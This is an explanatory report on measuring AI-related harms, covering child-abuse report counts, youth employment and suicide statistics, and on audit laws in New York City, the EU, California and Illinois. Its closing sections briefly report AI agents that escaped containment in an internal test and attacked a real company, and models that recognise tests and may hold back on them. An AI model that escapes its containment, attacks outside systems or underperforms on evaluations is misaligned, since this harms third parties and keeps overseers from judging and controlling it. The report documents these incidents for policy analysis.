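The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US hotline to which online companies must report child sexual abuse material they find. In 2023, NCMEC began counting reports linked to generative AI. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of this apparent 22-fold rise in one year came from one company. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the reports to Amazon AI Services, which had scanned the data it collected to train AI models. The scans flagged matches with a database of known images of real victims, according to Stanford CIS, a university research centre. These reports therefore concerned existing images found in training data, not images that AI had made. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material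 in AI training* (2026), Amazon and its subsidiaries filed only 64,195 reports of any kind in 2024. Amazon counts the 1,120,171 reports of suspected material it filed in 2025 separately from 26,500 reports of confirmed material.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a breakdown:

| What the report concerned | Approximate number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 |
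| Abuse material in other AI training data | 12,000 |
| Users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded images and typed prompts to try to make it | 30,000 |
| Users who altered abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation using AI, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, with too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |

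Without Amazon, the total is about 330,000, five times the 2024 figure. Some of that increase is probably real, since the tools became better and easier to get. But nobody can tell how much of it is real, because companies may also have searched harder.

In the equation $R = E \times h \times d$, Amazon's scanning raised $d$, the share of harms that somebody notices and reports. The hotline's total is especially sensitive to a single company's decisions because five companies sent more than 75 percent of the 21.3 million reports it received in 2025. A change in the law can also raise $d$. In 2024 Congress required companies to report child sex trafficking, and their reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC interprets this rise as a more realistic view of a crime that was already happening, which is far more plausible than trafficking increasing twelvefold in two years.

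The hotline exists to give police leads, and it escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025. It is a poor measure of how many children AI has harmed. Only 5,700 reports came directly from victims, and NCMEC says just over 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material had been identified since 2023. At the Australian survey's rate, a country with a million people aged 16 to 18 would have about 17,000 whose images someone had shared with some use of AI. The two figures count different things, but the survey clearly reaches many victims whom the hotline does not.

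### Young workers in exposed jobs

A 23-year-old who cannot find work as a programmer has no way of knowing whether AI is the reason, so a survey of job-seekers would not help much. Economists instead compare occupations. They call an occupation "exposed" if language models could do or speed up many of its tasks, and they compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after the technology arrived:

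$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{more exposed}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{less exposed}}$$

The subtraction, known as difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general recession. The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made this comparison with payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month from clients of ADP, a payroll company. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three it grew by about 10 percent. The difference is 21 percentage points, and young workers' employment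 in exposed jobs was

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, which counts against explanations such as a slump in the whole software industry.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and their own checks give reasons for caution. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT's release. However, they were back at about their 2018–2019 position by November 2022, and a return to normal should have stopped there. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 points. This could mean that something other than AI hurt graduates, or that AI replaces the kind of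 knowledge they bring. In a large national survey, the 2022–2024 gap was 2.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data.

The strongest rebuttal comes from Denmark, where researchers could see which employers had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government records of jobs and pay. Young people's employment had fallen in several exposed occupations there too. But their share of jobs changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. The data rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point. Since about 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most

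$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14 \text{ percentage points}$$

The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption explains less than a quarter of it.

This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of occupations, but the records end in December 2024, and the US gap kept widening after that. The method would also miss an employer that stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to do their work later. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimate towards zero. They argue that effects beyond the adopting workplaces were small, partly because nearly all workers who did not use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. But those workers had jobs, so their answers do not cover applicants whom nobody hired.

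Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation in the United States. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, shows that job advertisements in exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. It also points out that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks a narrow age group. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at each age and hires nobody for a year, it loses a quarter of its 22- to 25-year-olds as the oldest turn 26. This explains the start of the decline better than its length. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap in the payroll data almost unchanged. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to interest-rate shocks.

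Young Americans at the firms in ADP's data have clearly fallen behind in jobs exposed to AI, but how much of this is due to AI remains unsettled. Repeating the Danish study with records from 2025 and 2026 would do more to settle that question than another comparison of US occupations.

### Deaths too few to see in a national total

Suppose a country of 100 million people has 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, or 14,000 in all. If chatbots raised that number by 1 percent, 140 more people would die. But the total varies from year to year even when nothing has changed. If the deaths are independent of one another, the standard deviation of that variation is about the square root of the expected number:

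$$\sqrt{14{,}000} \approx 118$$

An excess of 140 or more would therefore occur by chance in about one year in eight. Comparing one year with the next is harder, because both counts vary and the standard deviation of their difference is about 167. A rise between two years would have to be about 470 deaths, or 3.3 percent, for an analyst to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a lasting 1 percent rise would take about 11 years of data from before chatbots and 11 from after. These figures are optimistic, because unemployment, drug use and many other things also change the number of suicides.

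Comparing heavy and light users would remove influences that affect both, as in the employment studies, but not random variation. Studying a narrower group would help more. If all 140 extra deaths occurred in an age group that normally has 1,000 suicides a year, the standard deviation of the yearly count would be about 32, and the rise would be more than four times that. Officials would probably notice the rise, but they would still need chat logs or interviews with families to link it to chatbots.

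National totals also show only the net effect of chatbots. OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT. If chatbots led 300 users to suicide in a year and prevented suicide among 300 others, the national suicide rate would not change.

National figures are most useful for detecting large harms to a group that the statistics already count separately. In the ADP data, employment across all ages rose by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, but it fell among young workers in exposed jobs. That decline is visible when employment is broken down by age and occupation, but not in the overall total. A biased hiring tool can change who gets a job without changing how many people have one, so its effect would appear only in figures that record applicants' race or sex. A few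 dozen bromide poisonings would be too few to notice in the total for all poisonings, but they could stand out if hospitals reported bromide separately, because the normal number is so low.

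## What happened where the law required audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish the results, including figures on whom the tools select by race and sex, and tell candidates about the tools. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes the law as the first to require independent bias tests of commercial machine learning software.

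### How the New York test works

The auditor works out how often the tool selects people from each group, then compares each rate with that of the group it selects most often:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

Suppose a tool selects 90 of 300 men (30 percent) and 42 of 200 women (21 percent) for an interview. The impact ratio for women is $0.21/0.30 = 0.70$, which is below the 0.8 threshold (the "four-fifths rule") in US employment guidelines. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

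Groves counts this standard test among the law's few successes, because every auditor now reports the same thing. It is still a rough measure, because auditors have to report ratios for combinations of race and sex, and some of those groups are small. If a tool passes 30 percent of White men and treats Black women the same, but only 20 Black women apply, their ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in four.

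The city's rules also let employers share an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, provided each employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, a ratio of 0.60. At another, it passes 30 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. In the pooled data, it passes 80 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.94, which is close to parity. A woman applying to the first employer could not tell from the pooled audit that the tool passes women there at a much lower rate than men.

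The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified, so it would have missed the bias in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

Very few employers published audit figures. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. In a companion study, Groves could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

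The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law.

Groves drew on around 15 interviews with auditors and other experts to explain what went wrong. Part of the problem was the law's scope. Early versions put the audit duty on the companies that build hiring software, but the final version put it on the employers who use it. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which in practice means the tool's output must be the main reason for a decision. An employer whose recruiters look at the software's score alongside the CV can argue that the score was just one factor. One interviewee, whose company helped employers prepare for audits, blamed the narrower scope on heavy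 lobbying by large employment companies.

The narrow definition matters more because each employer decides whether its own tool is covered, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the tool is not covered. An employer that expects an embarrassing ratio therefore has a good reason to read the definition narrowly.

Even employers who wanted an audit often struggled to supply the data, and auditors routinely describe getting data as their greatest obstacle. The employer has the legal duty to have the audit done, but the software vendor may hold the records. Many applicants also decline to state their race. The city's guidance does not let auditors infer missing demographic details, the way Garcia Bourrée and colleagues inferred gender from first names.

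Enforcement was also weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one.

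The department had particular difficulty with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it. The city has promised improvements.

More inspections would catch some offenders, but they would do little about employers who have a defensible argument that the law does not apply to them. A cheaper remedy would be to require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims the law does not apply to it, why. Researchers could then at least distinguish employers that don't use the software from those that use it but have decided the law does not apply to them.

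Groves concludes that the law failed to curb unjust hiring practices. The missing audits are good evidence that the law rarely worked as intended, but nobody measured whether hiring became fairer. Auditors did report that some companies had adopted broader safeguards because of the law. One interviewee called it "the first pancake", meaning that a first attempt is always poor but later ones depend on it.

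### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes it much clearer who needs an audit, because the European Commission names the platforms and search engines that the strictest rules cover. Each must undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, the auditor cannot have sold the company certain other services in the previous 12 months, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Large accounting and consulting firms have done most of this work.

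These audits are far broader than New York's. They cover many duties, including how the company handles illegal content, discloses advertising and assesses the risks it creates. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and negative overall opinions were common in the first round of reports, which came out in late 2024. Readers have to go through the conclusions for each duty to distinguish a platform that broke one minor rule from one that broke twenty important ones.

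Critics found the conclusions on risk the least informative. The act requires platforms to reduce risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures but does not define what would count, so auditors relied on benchmarks the companies supplied. In some reports the auditor declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the public learned least about the most disputed duties. Keller (2024) argues in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* that audits reward platforms for content decisions that are easy to standardise and count, which may not be the best decisions.

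Europe's experience suggests that an official list of companies can solve New York's problem of missing audits, but it doesn't help auditors judge what counts as adequate protection against a vague risk. Auditors will face the same difficulty once the European rules apply to ChatGPT's search function.

### California's register and its one compulsory audit

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026, but neither requires any company to have an audit. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and on any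 funding changes relevant to their independence.

The law is much weaker than the version that legislators debated in July. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version would have created a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard, one for minimum compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. BSA, a software industry association, says that amendments in late August removed the commission and its standards. The agency now only has to consider standards written by others.

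A voluntary audit can help a company if someone sues over harm from its AI system, because passing an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This could encourage more audits, but it could also lead companies to look for an easy audit.

The other law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who sends test prompts to a public chatbot would probably not need to register, because that research examines outputs, not internal controls.

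Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. They must tell the company what they could not assess and where they lacked access, which is useful because access can greatly affect what an audit finds. But the report goes to the audited company, and nobody has to publish it.

An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward therefore has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

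Connecticut and Virginia have set up similar frameworks, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) accurately describes California's framework as the infrastructure for a voluntary system.

A day later Newsom signed a law that does require audits, for companion chatbots open to children. Its main duties, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), begin in July 2027, 18 months before the register has to open. Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and an independent auditor must check the controls they use to comply. The lead auditor must sign the report under penalty of perjury. A rival bill with the same aim, AB 2023, stalled when it moved to the Senate's inactive file on 30 August,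 according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026).

The public will not be able to read the reports on individual chatbots. The Attorney General can request one for cause but must then keep it confidential. Parents and researchers will have to rely on the safety policy that each operator publishes.

The same law also requires an operator to preserve the relevant records for at least three years when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. This requirement may do more than the audits to provide evidence, since a court hearing a child's case should have a better chance of seeing the conversations.

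### Illinois audits the frontier developers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly third-party audits from January 2028. Dougherty (2026) called these audits a first in the nation. They apply to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

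Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the act defines by the same thresholds of casualties and damage as California's SB 53. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if one is, and how it handles risks from its internal use of the model. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and the framework.

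A company could therefore pass by making modest commitments and keeping them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The audits are still useful because an outsider cannot detect when a developer publishes an impressive plan and ignores it. The auditor's report must include any material departure from the plan, along with an explanation.

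The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. But the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable for documents that would help someone steal a model, but they would seriously hinder the audit if the company applied them to everything.

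Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that it was removed after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

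| Law | Who must have an audit | What the auditor checks | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers using covered hiring tools | Selection rates by race and sex | The public, in summary |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | Most of their duties under the act | The public, with redactions |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | The audited company |
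| California, SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots open to children | Controls needed to comply with the child safety rules | The operator, and the Attorney General on request |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | The public and the state, with redactions |

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The European, Californian and Illinois rules all ban fees that depend on the result, which stops a company from paying extra for a clean report. But the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor who expects to keep a client for a decade risks losing nine future contracts by being strict in the first year.

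The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

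For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditing an AI system is harder than reading a pollution meter and leaves more room for honest disagreement. But vaguer standards also make it easier to bias a result in the client's favour, so the conflict of interest is probably at least as serious in AI.

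In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, the environment and health and found large differences in who selects the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work. They concluded that audits are unlikely to make AI companies accountable without careful attention to these choices. In finance, for example, companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts, but after the Enron scandal the US Congress created a public board to inspect those firms and barred them from selling many other services to the same clients.

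None of the five schemes in the table has a regulator assign the auditor. California's register could make that possible, because the state could pick a qualified auditor from it at random and charge the company a standard fee. Random assignment would work badly if only three or four organisations could do the audits, which may well be the case for frontier models for some years. Until more organisations can, it would be easier to have a second auditor recheck a random sample of the work, which was part of what worked in Gujarat.

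### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year may miss what happens between visits. One answer is to station evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch tests as they happen and question staff on the day a problem appears. The investigators who visited OpenAI were still correcting basic misunderstandings on their last visit, whereas evaluators based there permanently would already have known the systems.

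The usual objection is that such evaluators would come to see things the company's way, because they would eat lunch with the staff they assess, depend on them for information, and perhaps hope to join them. Experience in banking gives this worry some support. US regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from the finance professor David Beim, which found in 2009 that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks before the financial crisis.

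The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every commercial reactor site. It employs them itself and limits how long each can stay at one plant. AI evaluators whom a regulator paid and rotated in the same way would have less to fear from a company than evaluators the company had invited. They would still need people elsewhere to review their conclusions.

Freedom to publish would also help. Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework, evaluators would publish their own review of a developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with the main claims. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise write about the developer's conduct during the review. In Illinois, the developer redacts the auditor's report and then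 publishes it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such differences visible. The levels describe how rigorously someone has checked a developer's claims about safety and security. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest level, verification is continuous and designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. No existing audit of a frontier developer comes close to the highest level.

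The levels would be useful even without a law, because "audited" can now mean anything from a few days of reading to months of testing with full access. They indicate how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. A company could advertise the high level of its audit without disclosing that the audit found it was doing badly.

### Standards that do not yet exist

Industry groups' main objection to California's laws was that they came too early. BSA called a state framework for verification organisations premature. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AI auditing has no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a register would lead to audits of inconsistent or questionable quality and "breed distrust".

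Europe's auditors had to use benchmarks from the companies they were auditing, and there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot is safe enough for a lonely 14-year-old. A state register could make a mediocre auditor look officially approved, even though California must display a notice that a listing is not an endorsement.

The lack of a standard is a weaker argument for waiting to require audits. New York had no standard bias audit for hiring tools until the city wrote one, and auditors learned to use it within months. The test was too narrow, but because it exists, its flaws are now well documented. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, agrees that safety audits work best against a defined standard, but she told CIO Dive that California's laws are a first step towards a system with more required audits.

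BSA's position is also awkward because it welcomed the removal of the commission that would have written the missing standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that BSA objected to a California-specific regime that could add to regulatory fragmentation, so it would presumably reply that the standards should come from national and international bodies. That would spare companies from meeting fifty different sets of rules, but California's auditors would have no common criteria until those bodies finished the standards.

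OpenAI supported both laws but said it would prefer Congress to set mandatory national requirements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger rules in an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He argues that qualified third parties should have to test powerful models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that a government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. No audit in New York, California or Illinois can lead to that. If one could, auditors would have real influence over which models reach the public, so companies would have a much stronger reason to influence the auditors.

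## Rules on immediate harms, rules on longer-term risks and the evidence each needs

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several AI laws. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), one bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline someone, and another requires companies that make software for clinical decisions to make a reasonable effort to limit any bias they know about or could foresee. A third requires companies that sell synthetic genes to check who their customers are and what they are ordering. Researchers have already measured how biased software kept Black patients from extra care. No one is known to have started an epidemic with an AI system's help, so the case for the law on synthetic genes has to rest on other evidence.

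### Two tracks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates some systems by their use and some models by their capabilities. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists the main duties as risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight.

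A company that sells CV-screening software will have to show that it meets these duties before it puts the software on the market. For most of the listed uses, the company will do this assessment itself. The employer must then monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months. A regulator who doubts the company's claims could run paired tests, compare error rates between groups, and read the logs to see whether recruiters ever overruled the software.

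Comparing groups requires data on characteristics such as ethnicity, which the Dutch student finance agency, for example, did not have. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the digital omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the act, widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make such comparisons a little easier.

The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The voluntary code of practice concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own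 evaluations of a model.

The two sets of rules overlap because the act's definition of systemic risk also covers actual damage to public health and fundamental rights. A general-purpose chatbot that led large numbers of users into delusions could arguably count as a systemic risk.

The rules on longer-term risks are the ones now in force. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the start of the AI Office's full enforcement role. But the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, as Leaseurope explains. The EU can therefore enforce rules against AI-assisted weapons before it can enforce the act's rules on hiring software, although researchers have been able to measure bias in hiring for decades. Discrimination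 and data protection law apply in the meantime.

### Three California laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It requires operators to have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Outsiders can check the referrals with a simple scripted test, in which a tester expresses such thoughts and sees whether a hotline number appears.

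From July 2027 operators must also report how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish the data. But the report may include only that number and the operator's protocols. Without the number of users, readers cannot calculate a referral rate.

A high count could result from a more sensitive detector rather than more users in distress. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law does not say what share of cases those methods must catch. Publishing the number of users and the detector's error rates would make the counts more useful without exposing anyone's conversations.

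An earlier version of the bill required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. The enacted law doesn't require them, but it lets injured users sue. They have to show that the operator's violation caused their injury, and the complete chat log is usually the best evidence of that.

SB 1119, the September 2026 law that requires audits of companion chatbots open to children, is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. Under the text published by CalMatters, an operator that relies only on public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) in its risk assessment must explain why. By default, children may use a chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. These limits apply without proof that a third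 hour would hurt a particular child, so rules on immediate harms can be precautionary too.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Under California's usual schedule, the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties start in July 2027. This appears to leave a six-month gap, although the duty to refer suicidal users of any age to a crisis service continues.

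SB 53, the frontier law, imposes different duties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main ones: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The assessments cover the developer's internal use of its models, which is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

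SB 53 requires a developer to publish a plan, follow it and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not require the developer to prove that its model is safe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "a very light-touch approach". The public can check whether the documents exist and whether they omit a promised test. Checking whether the developer followed its plan requires internal records or an employee willing to talk. The law's whistleblower protections, which Goodwin (2025) describes, may therefore produce better evidence than the published documents.

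| Rule | What the company must show | Evidence that could show it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The system meets duties on risk, data, transparency and oversight | Paired tests, error rates by group, logs | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | It tested the model and reduced the risks | Tests of the model, inspection of safeguards | In force |
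| California, SB 243 | It has a crisis protocol and refers users | Scripted tests, chat logs | In force, except the yearly counts |
| California, SB 53 | It published a safety framework and follows it | Published documents, internal records, whistleblowers | In force |

### Evidence about events that have not happened

ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no publicly known event since then has met SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the rate is below about 0.75 a year with 95 percent confidence. That upper limit would still mean a catastrophe every 16 months on average, so four years without one provide little reassurance. The calculation also assumes that future models will be no more dangerous than past ones, which people dispute.

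Regulators can break the risk into parts and look for evidence on each:

$$r = a \times c \times s \times g$$

Here $r$ is the expected number of catastrophes a year and $a$ is the number of serious attempts a year, whether by people or by the model itself. The chance that the model is capable enough is $c$, the chance that the developer's safeguards then fail is $s$, and the chance that everyone else's defences also fail is $g$. With $a = 100$, $c = 0.3$, $s = 0.1$ and $g = 0.01$, $r$ is 0.03, or about one catastrophe every 33 years. If $g$ were 0.1, there would be about one every three years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

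A capability test measures what a model can do when a tester tells it to try, which is relevant to $c$. A behaviour test measures what the model does without such an instruction, which helps to estimate how often it might start an attack itself. AISI's replay of the July incident was a behaviour test. Its results are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

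Near misses provide evidence about $s$ and $g$ outside the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's containment had failed and that a real company's defences could fail too. The attack could not show how many such attacks would occur before one killed 50 people. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that factories had 300 harmless accidents for every major injury. Later researchers found no such fixed ratio, and there is no reason to expect one for AI.

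Even so, near misses can persuade officials to act. In September 2026, Newsom ordered new safety rules amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Inspectors can also check the safeguards directly, by hiring people to try to break a model's filters or by checking who has access to its weights. A developer may pass such an inspection and still have a dangerous model, but a failed inspection would be a good reason to act before anyone gets hurt. California's gene law reduces $g$ for biological attacks. It is useful whether or not AI models turn out to be good at biology, so legislators could justify it with much weaker evidence about the models.

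### One hacking test, from task to risk

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and instructed it to attack. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

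AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. To get from the score to a judgement about catastrophic risk, a regulator has to make five inferences, and any of them could fail:

1. The score is close to the model's true success rate. With only ten attempts, the 95 percent range runs from about 7 to 65 percent.
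2. The model did as well as it could. A determined attacker might give it better tools or more computing power, and a model that recognised the test might hold back. In either case, the score would be too low.
3. The simulation resembles a real network. Nobody was defending this one, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms, so the score may be too high.
4. Dangerous people could use the model this way, or it would do so unprompted. The test did not measure the safeguards on the public product, who has access to the model, or what it does without instructions.
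5. A successful attack would cause catastrophic damage. Taking over a small office network is a long way from causing a billion dollars of damage. But an attacker can try many networks. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

The third inference was supported three months after this test, when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Those agents ran on different models from the ones tested, but it is now hard to argue that hacking skills in simulations don't transfer to real targets. The last two inferences remain the weakest, and more hacking tests of the same kind would not strengthen them.

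A success in a capability test is also more informative than a failure. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The result therefore showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Developers who report that a model failed a test of a dangerous capability should explain where it failed and how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

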